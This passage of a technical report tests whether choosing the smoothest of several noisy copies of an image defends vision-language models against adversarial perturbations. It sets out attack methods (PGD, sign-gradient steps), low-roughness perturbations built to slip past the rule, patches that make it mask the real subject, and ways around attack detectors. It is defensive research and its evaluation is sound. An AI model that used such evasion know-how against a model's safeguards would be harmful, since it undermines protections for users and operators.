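# Choosing Among Noisy Copies of an Input by Total Variation: Is Smoothness a Reliable Sign of a Clean Image?

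## Adversarial images, total variation and the selection rule

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model errs on it. The inputs in question here are images, and the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Some defences leave the model alone and treat the image before it reaches the model. One such treatment makes several randomised copies of the incoming image, measures how rough each copy is, and passes on the smoothest. Roughness here means total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so the rule can go by the name of TV selection. (The "total variation distance" of statistics, a gap between two probability distributions, is a different thing.)

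The rule depends on the assumption that adversarial perturbations make an image rougher, so a smoother copy is probably cleaner. That sounds plausible, and we can check part of it by hand on a patch of nine pixels. The rest needs experiments, but many of the published ones test related methods, mainly one that computes a new, smooth image instead of choosing among copies. Good results for that method don't necessarily show that TV selection works.

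### Perturbations and budgets

A computer stores a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, though researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changed each number by at most one, so that a 128 could become a 127 or a 129, nobody looking at the photograph would notice. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) test changes of this size on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with written labels. CLIP's accuracy on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, falls from 87.40% to 1.00%.

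The largest change the attacker may make to any value in the image is called the budget, written ε (epsilon). In the example ε is 1/255, or about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. If x is the clean image and u the attacked one, no value in u may differ from the corresponding value in x by more than ε, and all values in u must stay between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) also describes budgets that limit the combined size of all the changes, or the number of values that change. The choice of budget matters for any defence based on roughness, because a cap on the largest change lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while a cap on the number of changes permits a few glaring dots.

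The attacker computes the perturbation from the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small step makes the answer worse. The attacker moves all the values a little in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Fu and Zhang's figures come from ten rounds of this procedure, a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) ran a refined version against LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images and captions them. More rounds and finer steps made the attack stronger.

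The resulting adversarial pattern is closely fitted to one model's computations. Random noise of the same size is not, so its effects on the model's output have no particular direction and largely cancel. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) makes the same distinction between attacks and noise, which is the basis for the hope that noise can be used against attacks.

### What the attacker knows and wants

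An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the particular answer the attacker chose. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its full structure and parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, but Nicolae and colleagues describe two methods that still work. The attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real one, or estimate the effect of small changes from the model's outputs without using gradients. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know the structure or the training data but not the parameters.

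An attack is fixed if the attacker made it without regard to the defence, and adaptive if the attacker designed it with the defence in mind. A white-box attack can still be a fixed attack. In the main tests of Chen and colleagues, the attacker has complete access to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to the correct answers but optimises against the bare model, and the defence is added only afterwards. Without a defence, these attacks lower the model's captioning score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, from 115.13 to 14.95 at a budget of 4/255. The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people. Recovering most of this loss shows only that a defence can disrupt perturbations made for the undefended model.

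An adaptive attacker against TV selection would know how many copies the defender makes, the distribution of the noise, and that the defender picks the copy with the lowest TV, but not which noise the defender is about to draw. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an "oblivious adversary", meaning one with full knowledge of the algorithm but no control over its randomness. The term is easy to confuse with "defense-oblivious", which Chen and colleagues use for an attacker who ignores the defence altogether.

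The 2024 paper also gives a condition under which randomness helps against an opponent who picks the worst possible input. If there are several equally good ways of doing the task and no single input defeats all of them, choosing among them at random does better than any fixed rule. For noisy copies, this means that no single perturbation within the budget should fool the model under nearly every draw of the noise. If such a perturbation exists, keeping the draw secret helps little.

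### Total variation by hand

For a greyscale image x, with x(i, j) the value in row i and column j, the definition is

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|.

The first sum runs over all pairs of vertical neighbours, the second over all pairs of horizontal neighbours. For a colour image one adds up the three channels. Another common version squares the differences:

TVsq(x) = Σ (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + Σ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))².

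*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021) uses the squared version of total variation and divides it by the number of values in the image. The division changes the scale but not the ranking of images of equal size.

A 3 by 3 pixel patch has six vertical and six horizontal pairs of neighbours, twelve in all. The table shows both versions calculated for three such patches.

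| Patch | Rows | TV | Squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 0.5 0.5 / 0.5 0.5 0.5 / 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre raised by 0.1 | 0.5 0.5 0.5 / 0.5 0.6 0.5 / 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Checkerboard | 0.6 0.5 0.6 / 0.5 0.6 0.5 / 0.6 0.5 0.6 | 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 |

The altered pixel in the middle has four neighbours, so it contributes four differences. In a corner it would have only two, and TV would be 0.2. In the checkerboard all twelve pairs of neighbours differ, so its TV is three times that of the patch with the raised centre. Both patches fit the same per-pixel budget, since no pixel in either differs from the flat patch by more than 0.1. The roughness a perturbation adds therefore depends on how the changes are arranged as well as on their size.

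If the centre of the patch is 0.8 instead of 0.6, TV becomes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, the same as for the checkerboard, but the squared version is 0.36 against the checkerboard's 0.12. Ranking copies by the squared version may therefore select a different copy than ranking them by TV. If instead the first two columns are 0.5 and the right-hand column is 0.9, as at the outline of a bright object, three pairs differ by 0.4 and TV is again 1.2. TV therefore cannot distinguish this outline from a checkerboard that an attacker added.

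### Where the measure comes from

TV came into image processing as a tool against noise. In 1992 Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed to clean a noisy image by searching for another image that has low TV but remains close to the noisy one. *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (2024) has the idea in a form now common. Given a distorted image x′, find the image x that minimises

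½ ‖x − x′‖² + λ · TV(x).

The first part is half the sum of the squared differences between the two images. It is called the fidelity term because it grows as x moves away from the input. The second part grows with roughness, and the number λ (lambda) sets the relative weight of the two parts. Without the fidelity term, a uniformly grey rectangle would be a solution, though a useless one, because its TV is 0, the lowest possible value.

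The patch with the raised centre shows how the two parts interact. If the eight outer pixels stay at 0.5 and the centre drops from 0.6 to 0.5 + t, the quantity to minimise is ½(0.1 − t)² + 4λt. With λ = 0.01, the minimum is at t = 0.06, so the centre drops to 0.56 and TV falls from 0.4 to 0.24. When λ is 0.025 or more, the centre drops to 0.5, which removes the dot.

Absolute differences suit this purpose better than squared ones because they don't favor blurred edges. A row that jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 between two pixels and a row that climbs there in two steps of 0.2 have the same TV, 0.4. The squared differences sum to 0.16 for the jump but 0.08 for the slope, so choosing the lower sum would favor the blurred edge. Texture still raises TV, however. The 2024 paper notes that plain TV denoising removes useful fine detail along with the unwanted kind, and adds a mask to the formula to limit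 the damage.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) applied TV minimisation to adversarial perturbations. Crediting the 1992 work, it argues that TV measures fine-scale variation, so lowering it should remove small perturbations, and it builds a defence on that idea. Osher co-wrote a similar proposal, *Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* (2018). These methods compute a new image, so this report calls the approach TV reconstruction. Some authors call it total variance minimisation.

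### Selecting instead of reconstructing

TV selection borrows the measure and drops the computation of a new image. Let x′ be the incoming image, attacked or not.

1. Draw K patterns of random noise, each the size of the image.
2. Add each pattern to x′ and cut off values below 0 or above 1. The results are K noisy copies.
3. Compute the TV of every copy.
4. Pass the copy with the least TV to the model and discard the others.

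The model runs only once. For the cat photograph, step 3 takes about 300,000 subtractions per copy, which is far less computation than one run of a large image model.

This example applies the rule to the patch with the raised centre, using K = 2 and two artificially simple noise patterns. The first lowers only the centre by 0.1, which gives a flat patch with a TV of 0. The second lowers only one corner by 0.1, which gives a TV of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The rule selects the first copy, which removes the bright centre whether it was an attacker's work or a reflection in the cat's eye. Real noise changes all nine pixels at once, so a draw is very unlikely to flatten the centre and leave the rest alone.

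There are two reasons to hope the procedure works. The first is that randomness alone may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* argues that noise introduces deviations the attacker could not foresee, and that these can disrupt the pattern. Chen and colleagues show how delicate the tuning can be, though they shift the image instead of adding noise. In one case, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a wrong answer about an attacked photograph, but answers correctly when the researchers shift every pixel three places, wrapping those that fall off one edge around to the other. A shift of fourteen pixels does not help. The model cuts its input into square tiles fourteen pixels wide, so this shift keeps the arrangement of pixels inside each tile. In Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, two other models of this kind, most shifts also weaken the attack substantially, except those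 by whole multiples of the tile width, while accuracy on clean images stays comparatively stable.

This is good evidence that adversarial perturbations are fragile, but it doesn't support the other assumption, that the noisy copy with the least TV retains the least of the perturbation. A displacement hardly changes TV, because almost every pixel stays next to its old neighbours, yet the attack lost its force. Evidently an image can become less harmful without becoming smoother, so low TV may not identify the copy with the least surviving perturbation.

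Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, as Akan and colleagues note, although they use TV to make attacks look more natural. An attacker who changes pixels without regard to their neighbours breaks up this similarity and raises TV. If some draws of noise happen to counteract the perturbation, those copies should be slightly smoother than the rest, and the rule should select them. But the perturbation may add little roughness, or the draws that lower TV may do so by smoothing away real detail, such as the cat's fur. Adding noise also does not remove the perturbation. Each copy is the clean image plus the same perturbation δ plus noise, so "least survives" can only mean that the noise in one copy happens to cancel more of δ than the noise in the others.

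### No fidelity term

Reconstruction searches all possible images and can produce one much smoother than its input, whereas selection must choose one of K noisy copies. On a flat patch, where the input's TV is already 0, every copy is rougher than the input, so selection can only choose the least rough.

The reconstruction formula also includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the input, which selection lacks. Step 4 compares the copies only by TV, so a copy that lost half the picture would win if it were smooth enough. Only the way the defender made the copies keeps the chosen one near the input. This is a fair safeguard with moderate additive noise, because every copy is then roughly the same distance from the input, but not with other ways of randomising. *GraCIAS* (2020), for example, randomises an image with random filters that blur it. It does not choose among the blurred versions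 by TV, but if it did, it would tend to choose the most heavily blurred one, regardless of what had happened to the perturbation.

### What the defender has to decide

"Make several noisy copies" leaves several choices open, including the number of copies, K. Defences that run the model on every copy and combine the answers by vote keep K small because each copy requires another model run. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, describe one with five copies, and *SmoothGuard* (2025) uses ten random evaluations per input. *VALD* (2026) also works with several altered versions of an image. Its score against one attack is 0.689 with two versions, 0.716 with six and 0.717 with twelve, so it gains almost nothing after six. These figures are a poor guide to choosing K for TV selection. Extra copies make a vote more stable, but they give TV selection more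 candidates from which to pick an extreme. TV selection also needs so little computation per copy that K could run into the hundreds.

The strength of the noise is harder to choose. Nutfullin and colleagues added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is about six times an attacker's budget of 4/255. *RECAP* (2026) tests vision-language models with noise of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and describes the strongest setting as clearly visible, although one can still identify what the question is about. Stronger noise is more likely to mask a perturbation, but it is also more likely to hide the subject of the image. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains a small extra network to choose the strength for each image. Training it only for correct answers favours weak noise, which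 may leave the model more open to attack, so the method adds a second training term that favours stronger noise.

The noise has to be drawn anew for each image, whatever its strength. In the code that Nutfullin and colleagues audited, the random-number generator starts from the same five seeds for every image, so all images of the same shape receive the same five noise patterns. An attacker who learned the seeds would know the noise in advance.

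A defender may also mix copies with light and heavy noise. This does little harm in a vote across the copies, but it changes what the comparison measures under TV selection. Noise adds roughness, so a lightly noised copy can be selected simply because it received less noise. Using the same strength for every copy at least removes this difference in noise level.

Finally, the rule can work on the whole image or on blocks. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) proposes SmoothVLM, a voting defence against attacks confined to one patch of the image. It masks random pixels across the entire image because the defender does not usually know where the patch is. A selection rule could instead cut the image into blocks, take the smoothest version of each, and join them. The photograph of the cat has 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so ten copies allow 10¹⁹⁶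 different mosaics, compared with ten candidates under the whole-image rule. This makes the search for low TV far more powerful, but also more likely to remove fine detail such as the cat's whiskers. The defender also has to decide whether to count differences across the seams between blocks towards the total.

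## What calculation shows about perturbations, noise and the smoothest copy

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, says of TV reconstruction that encouraging smoothness "may lead to the removal of adversarial perturbations". TV selection works only if the perturbation makes the image rougher and the noisy copies retain different amounts of it, with the smoothest retaining the least. Both conditions can be checked without a trained model, because TV is a sum of differences and the defender knows the distribution of the noise.

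Apart from a few standard formulas, the figures below were calculated for this report and are not published results. They assume a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values and 299,712 pairs of neighbouring values. Some budgets are given in grey levels of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 is eight levels.

### When a perturbation makes an image rougher

Take two neighbouring values that differ by g in the clean image, and suppose the attacker moves each of them up or down by exactly ε. The fast gradient sign method, which Akan and colleagues describe as one step along the sign of the gradient, makes changes of this kind. Suppose also that the two directions are independent, like two coin tosses. Half the time both values move the same way and still differ by g. A quarter of the time they move apart, to g + 2ε, and a quarter of the time they move towards each other, to |g − 2ε|.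 The expected difference is therefore

½ g + ¼ (g + 2ε) + ¼ |g − 2ε|.

When g is smaller than 2ε, this equals ε + g/2, a rise of ε − g/2. When g is 2ε or more, it equals g, so there is no rise.

Two cases with a budget of eight levels show why. If the clean values differ by 20 levels, the attacked values differ by 4, 20 or 36, and the average is still 20. If the clean values differ by 4 levels, moving them towards each other makes them cross and leaves them 12 levels apart. The possible differences are then 12, 4 and 20, and the average is 10. All of the added roughness comes from these crossings, which cannot happen where the clean difference is large.

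| Clean difference (levels) | Average rise, budget 8/255 | Average rise, budget 4/255 | Average rise, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a completely flat image, the eight-level perturbation raises TV from 0 to about 9,400. In a made-up example closer to a photograph, 70% of neighbouring pairs differ by 2 levels, as on a slightly uneven wall, and 30% differ by 30 levels, as in fur. The clean TV is about 12,200, and the increase depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Eight levels raise TV by 47% and four levels by 20%, with all of the increase coming from the wall-like pairs. One level doesn't raise it on average, because every pair already differs by at least 2 levels, yet one level was enough for Fu and Zhang's attack on CLIP.

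The changes made by a real attack needn't resemble coin tosses. If q is the probability that two neighbours move in opposite directions, and each is equally likely to be the one that goes up, the expected rise is q(2ε − g) for g below 2ε and zero for larger g. Coin tosses are the case q = ½. An attack that mostly moves neighbouring pixels in the same direction has a smaller q and adds less roughness for the same ε. Attacks that take many small steps can also change some pixels by less than ε. If the changes are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the rise on a flat area is two thirds of what coin tosses produce.

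With squared TV, independent changes of ±ε raise the expected squared difference by 2ε² for every pair of neighboring pixels, flat or textured, because the cross terms average to zero. The perturbation therefore raises the total even in fur, unlike with ordinary TV, but fur's own squared differences are large, so the relative increase is small. At a budget of one level, the squared total of the invented photograph rises by only 0.7%.

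Banić and Elezović (2026), in *Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 3*, prove a similar result for histograms, where TV is the sum of the absolute differences between counts in neighbouring bins. Random fluctuation increases the average difference between two bins with the same expected count. But if the expected counts differ, the average absolute difference approaches the difference between them exponentially fast as the sample grows, so the fluctuation adds almost nothing. They correct for this by subtracting the expected counts from the observed ones before taking the differences. The equivalent for images would be to subtract the clean image, which the defender doesn't have. Subtracting a constant from the finished total, such as the typical TV of a cat photograph, doesn't have the same effect.

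### Perturbations that add little or no roughness

A perturbation can't change an image's TV by more than the perturbation's own TV, so an attacker can limit any increase by choosing a perturbation with low TV. For example, brightening every value by eight levels uses the whole budget, but this perturbation has a TV of 0 and leaves the image's TV unchanged, provided no value is clipped at the upper limit.

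A slow ramp, in which the change runs evenly from −8 levels at the left edge to +8 at the right, comes close to this. Each row contributes 16 levels in total, however many pixels it has. The 224 rows in each of three channels together contribute about 42, less than half a per cent of the 9,400 that coin tosses add to a flat image at the same budget. On a photograph, the ramp increases some differences and reduces others, so it raises or lowers TV by at most about 42.

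An attacker can make an image smoother than the original by lowering its contrast. Suppose the attacker moves every value 6.3% of the way towards mid-grey. Black and white values move furthest, by eight levels, so the change fits the budget of 8/255. Every difference between neighbours shrinks by 6.3%, and so does TV. If all the values in a region lie within 16 levels of one another, the attacker can remove this faint texture altogether by setting them all to the middle of that range, which brings the region's TV to 0.

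These calculations prove that the budget sets no lower limit on roughness, so the assumption behind TV selection has to rest on what attacks usually look like. They don't prove that a ramp or a loss of contrast would fool a particular model. An attack with a TV penalty, such as the one by Akan and colleagues, searches for a perturbation that is both smooth and harmful.

### How much the noisy copies differ in roughness

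The rest of the calculation uses a flat image at 0.5, the case in which a coin-toss perturbation raises TV the most. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Noise this weak almost never pushes a value below 0 or above 1, so clipping doesn't matter.

Before the attack, the difference between two neighbours in a noisy copy is the difference between two independent draws. It has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.141, and an average size of 0.113. Across all pairs, the expected TV is about 33,800. Individual copies stay close to this value because TV sums so many pairs. The differences are not quite independent, since one unusually bright value enlarges up to four of them. Each difference shares a pixel with up to six others, and the sizes of two such differences have a correlation of 0.22. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation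 of TV from 47 to about 71, which is 0.2% of the average.

The rule is therefore choosing among ten copies that differ very little in total variation. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an average gap of 3.078 standard deviations between the largest and smallest of ten normal draws. The smallest is on average half that distance below the mean, or about 1.54 standard deviations. The total variation of the smoothest of ten copies is then about 110 below the average, or 0.3%.

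Adding more copies makes the smoothest one smoother only slowly. The largest or smallest of n normal draws is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this bound along with several closer approximations. For a million copies the bound is 5.3, so the smoothest copy would on average be at most about 1.1% smoother than the rest.

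These numbers stay on the same scale for busier images. Each value belongs to at most four pairs, so changing it changes TV by at most four times as much. For independent noise of 0.1, this limits the standard deviation of TV to about 155 for any image.

Now add the perturbation. Half of the neighbouring pairs move together and keep a difference of 0, while the other half end up 2ε, or 0.063, apart. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give the formula for the average absolute value of a fixed difference m plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s:

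s √(2/π) · exp(−m²/2s²) + m · [1 − 2Φ(−m/s)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With s = 0.141, the formula gives 0.1128 for m = 0 and 0.1238 for m = 0.063. The perturbation therefore adds about 0.011 to half of the pairs, or roughly 1,640 to the whole image. This is a rise of 4.8%, far less than the 9,400 it added before the noise, because the noise already makes neighbours differ by more than the attack does.

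A rise of 1,640 is still about 23 times the standard deviation among the copies, so anyone who knew that the clean image was flat could recognise the attack at once. TV selection can't detect the rise because it compares noisy copies of the same attacked image. All ten copies carry the extra 1,640 on average, so it cancels out in the comparison.

At a strong outline, where m = 0.4, the same formula gives an expected roughness of 0.4002, so noise that adds 0.113 to a flat pair adds only 0.0002 here. A perturbation does not noticeably raise the expected roughness of such an outline either.

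### How much of the perturbation the smoothest copy cancels

To find out how much of the perturbation δ a copy's noise n cancels, one can multiply the two value by value, add up the products, and compare the sum with the same calculation for δ and itself:

cancelled share = −(n · δ) / (δ · δ).

A share of 1 would mean that the noise contains a complete negative of the perturbation δ. At 0, the noise neither opposes nor reinforces δ overall, and at negative values it reinforces δ. For Gaussian noise, the share has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ/(ε√N), where N is the number of values. Here the standard deviation is 0.1/(0.0314 × 388), or about 0.8%.

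If the defender could pick the draw that best opposes the perturbation, the best of ten would cancel about 1.3% of it. The noise is three times as large as the perturbation in a typical pixel, but across all 150,528 values, accidental matches and mismatches between the two nearly balance. A draw that cancels 10% of the perturbation would be 12 standard deviations from the mean, with a chance of less than 1 in 10³³.

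TV selection does worse than this because it picks the smoothest draw, which is usually a different one. When the attacker has pushed two neighboring pixels apart, TV falls if the brighter one comes down or the darker one goes up. Such a change opposes the attack only if the pixel that the attacker brightened is still the brighter one. With noise of 0.1, this is true in only 67% of these pairs. In the other 33%, making the pair smoother moves the values further in the attacker's direction. Over the whole image, the correlation between a copy's smoothness and the share of δ it cancels is about 0.36. The smoothest of ten copies cancels about 0.45% of the perturbation on average.

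| Copies | Smoothest copy below average TV | Perturbation cancelled by the best-opposed copy | Perturbation cancelled by the smoothest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* discusses the general problem. When two measures are correlated but not identical, the probability that the best of n candidates on one is also the best on the other approaches 1/n as n grows. As the number of copies increases, the smoothest one cancels slightly more of the perturbation but is less likely to be the copy that cancels the most.

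At a smaller budget of 1/255, the best-opposed of ten copies cancels more of the perturbation, about 10%, because the noise is some 25 times larger than the attack. The smoothest of ten still cancels only about 0.5%. Smoothness is an even poorer guide to the best draw at this budget because the value the attacker brightened is the brighter one in only 52% of the pushed-apart pairs, hardly better than chance.

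The calculation treats all values as equally important to the model, which is unlikely to be true. If only 1% of them matter, about 1,500 values, the noise has far fewer values to match, and the draw out of ten that best opposes the relevant part of the perturbation cancels nearly 13% of it. The smoothest copy still cancels about 0.45%, whichever values the model relies on, because its noise opposes each changed value by the same small amount on average.

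Choosing the smoothest copy works even less well in textured regions. Where neighbouring pixels differ by much more than the noise, the noise can't change which of the two is brighter. TV then falls when the noise darkens the bright hairs in the cat's fur and lightens the gaps between them, but the attacker's random perturbation is unrelated to that pattern. In such regions, the smoothest copy on average cancels none of the perturbation and instead reduces the fur's contrast by a similarly tiny amount.

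Choosing the smoothest version of each block separately cancels more of the perturbation than choosing among whole images. With 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and ten versions of each, ignoring the seams, the average cancellation on the flat image rises by a factor of roughly 14, the square root of 196, to about 6%. It rises because each choice has to match far fewer values. This is the highest cancellation from any way of choosing noisy copies by smoothness in this calculation, and it still leaves 94% of the perturbation in place. The estimate for fur remains zero, while the loss of real contrast also grows by a factor of about 14.

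These figures don't rule out that noise could disrupt an attack without cancelling any of it. But then a single noisy copy would protect nearly as well as the smoothest of ten, so the protection would come mainly from the noise rather than the selection. A test of TV selection therefore needs a control that passes on a randomly chosen copy.

### Copies that receive different amounts of noise

Even when all copies receive noise of the same nominal strength, the overall size of the noise varies from one draw to the next, by about 0.18% with 150,528 values. On the clean flat image, this variation accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in TV among the copies, so the smoothest copy is mostly the one whose noise happened to be weakest.

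Deliberate differences in noise strength affect the choice of copy more than anything else. If one copy of the flat image receives noise of 0.1 and another receives 0.099, their expected TVs differ by about 340, more than three times the standard deviation of the difference between two copies. The rule picks the copy with slightly less noise about 9,996 times in 10,000. If a defender mixed the three strengths from *RECAP*, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the expected TVs would be about 16,900, 33,800 and 67,600, and the rule would always return the copy with the weakest noise.

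The problem gets worse if the defender includes the untouched input as a candidate, perhaps to protect accuracy on clean images. TV selection would then return the attacked flat image unchanged, because its TV is about 9,400 without noise and about 35,500 with it. Any picture tends to have a lower TV without added noise, because noise with an average of zero can't lower the expected difference between two neighbouring pixels.

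The defender could try to correct for noise strength by dividing each copy's TV by the standard deviation of its noise. This works on a flat image, where TV grows in proportion to the noise. At strong outlines TV hardly depends on the noise, so dividing by a larger standard deviation gives the noisier copy a lower score, and the correction would favour heavy noise in detailed pictures. A better correction would need the expected TV of the clean image at each noise strength, which again the defender doesn't know.

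Blur has an even larger effect than weak noise. If the defender adds noise of 0.1 to the clean flat image and then averages each value over the 3 by 3 square around it, the expected TV falls by 81%, to about 6,500. This copy has a lower TV than unblurred copies with the same noise every time. Averaging weakens a coin-toss perturbation, because ups and downs in neighbouring pixels offset each other. But the blurred copy's TV is lower by a comparable margin when there is no attack, and a slow-ramp perturbation passes through the blur almost unchanged.

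Random resizing creates a less obvious bias. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence by Xie and colleagues that scales a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then pads it with black to make a square of 331. The TV of a flat grey image at 0.5 then comes entirely from the outline where grey meets black. At 299 pixels, with black on all four sides, the outline contributes about 1,790. At 330 pixels, the padding is only one row and one column, and the outline contributes 990. The defence doesn't select by TV, but if that rule were added, it would choose the larger copy whether or not anyone had attacked the image.

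### Masked copies and rough patches

Copies can also differ in which parts of the input they contain. The 2019 review describes a TV reconstruction method that picks pixels at random and computes a smooth image consistent with them, so the perturbation on the other pixels has no direct influence on the result. Masking discards pixels in this way and adding noise doesn't, so with masking we can construct a case where TV selection works well.

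Suppose the attacker may change only one square of 32 by 32 pixels in the flat grey image, but may give those pixels any values, and fills the square with independent random values between 0 and 1. Neighbours inside this patch differ by one third on average, and the patch has a total TV of about 2,080, including its border. The defender makes copies without noise, each with a different square of 64 by 64 pixels painted grey. If the grey squares move in steps of 32 pixels, 36 copies are enough for one of them to cover the patch completely, wherever it is. That copy has a TV of 0. Any copy that leaves part of the patch visible has a higher TV, so selecting the copy with the lowest TV removes the whole attack.

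Unlike with noisy copies, a single candidate here lacks the perturbation entirely, and the perturbation is the main reason the candidates differ in TV. Both conditions matter. Against an attack that changes every pixel, the best mask would remove only 8% of the perturbation, along with 8% of the picture. If the defender used ten randomly placed masks instead of the full set of 36, they could easily all fail to cover the patch.

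Very small attacks also fit the favourable case, at least on a plain background. Akan and colleagues mention attacks that change a single pixel, which people can usually see as an artefact. Changing one pixel by 0.5 in all three channels adds 6 to the TV of a flat image. This increase would be too small to notice among noisy copies, whose TV has a standard deviation of 71, but it would be the only difference among masked copies without noise.

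The trouble starts when the picture contains a real object. Put the cat back, with its face filling one of the squares that the defender masks, and leave the background plain. If neighbouring values in the face differ by 20 levels on average, the face has a TV of about 1,900 and the random patch is still the roughest thing in the picture. The rule covers the patch. At 25 levels the face has a TV of about 2,370, and the rule covers the face instead. The model then receives the attacker's patch intact and no cat's face to set against it, which is worse than having no defence. (The outline of the painted square adds some TV of its own, so the exact crossover depends on the fill colour.)

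An attacker can cause this deliberately by restricting the random values in the patch to half their range, from 0.25 to 0.75. That halves the patch's TV to about 1,040, well below that of the face in either version. The attacker would then have less freedom to fool the model, and only an experiment could show whether enough remained. The rule also damages clean pictures, because it always passes on one of the masked copies. Without a patch, it covers the roughest square it can, which in a photograph of a cat against a plain wall will usually be part of the cat.

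## Measurements of clean and attacked images

The calculations so far used simple patterns in place of real attacks. Researchers have measured real attacks since at least 2016, mostly to build detectors, which flag attacked images instead of repairing them. The best-known detectors of that period used statistics other than TV, so their results are only indirect evidence about the assumption behind TV selection. But they show whether attacked images look unusual and how often clean images look just as unusual.

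### The last principal components

Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns learned from a collection of images. The patterns are ordered by how much the images vary along them, starting with the most. In photographs, the early patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the late ones are mostly fine detail with very small weights. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that attacks enlarge these late weights. They divided each weight by its usual spread, then computed the variance of each image's late weights. For CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, they used the weights from the 2,500th onwards, out of 3,072 per image.

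Hendrycks and Gimpel tried one attack that takes a single step of ten grey levels along the sign of the gradient, and another that takes repeated steps of one level. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the single large step, the AUROC was 100% on all three datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs of 64 by 64 pixels). Against the repeated small steps, it was still 100% on MNIST, but 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. They gave no false-alarm rate for any threshold, and the rate could be high even with an AUROC of 92%. They also tried to produce attacks whose late weights had a normal variance, but found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

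Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined this detector and nine others with a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model output a given wrong class. On MNIST they found the same difference in the late components but traced it to the edges of the images. The digits are centered on a black background, so the border pixels of clean images are almost always exactly 0. The last components consist mainly of those pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so an attack that makes a border pixel even slightly positive gets an enormous score. This is probably why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every one-step attack on MNIST more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images.

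The size of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement about CIFAR-10, because a statistic that reacts to changes of ten levels per value can easily miss changes of less than one. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by ten levels gives a combined change of 2.17 on the 0 to 1 scale, measured as the square root of the summed squares. In a related experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack averaged 0.43. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.169 against an undefended network, which is about 0.8 levels per value if the scale was the same. The comparison is rough because the networks differed.

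Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector deliberately by changing only the early components, so attacks don't have to disturb the late ones. Searches the year before had evidently failed because the search method was limited.

### Filter statistics and false alarms

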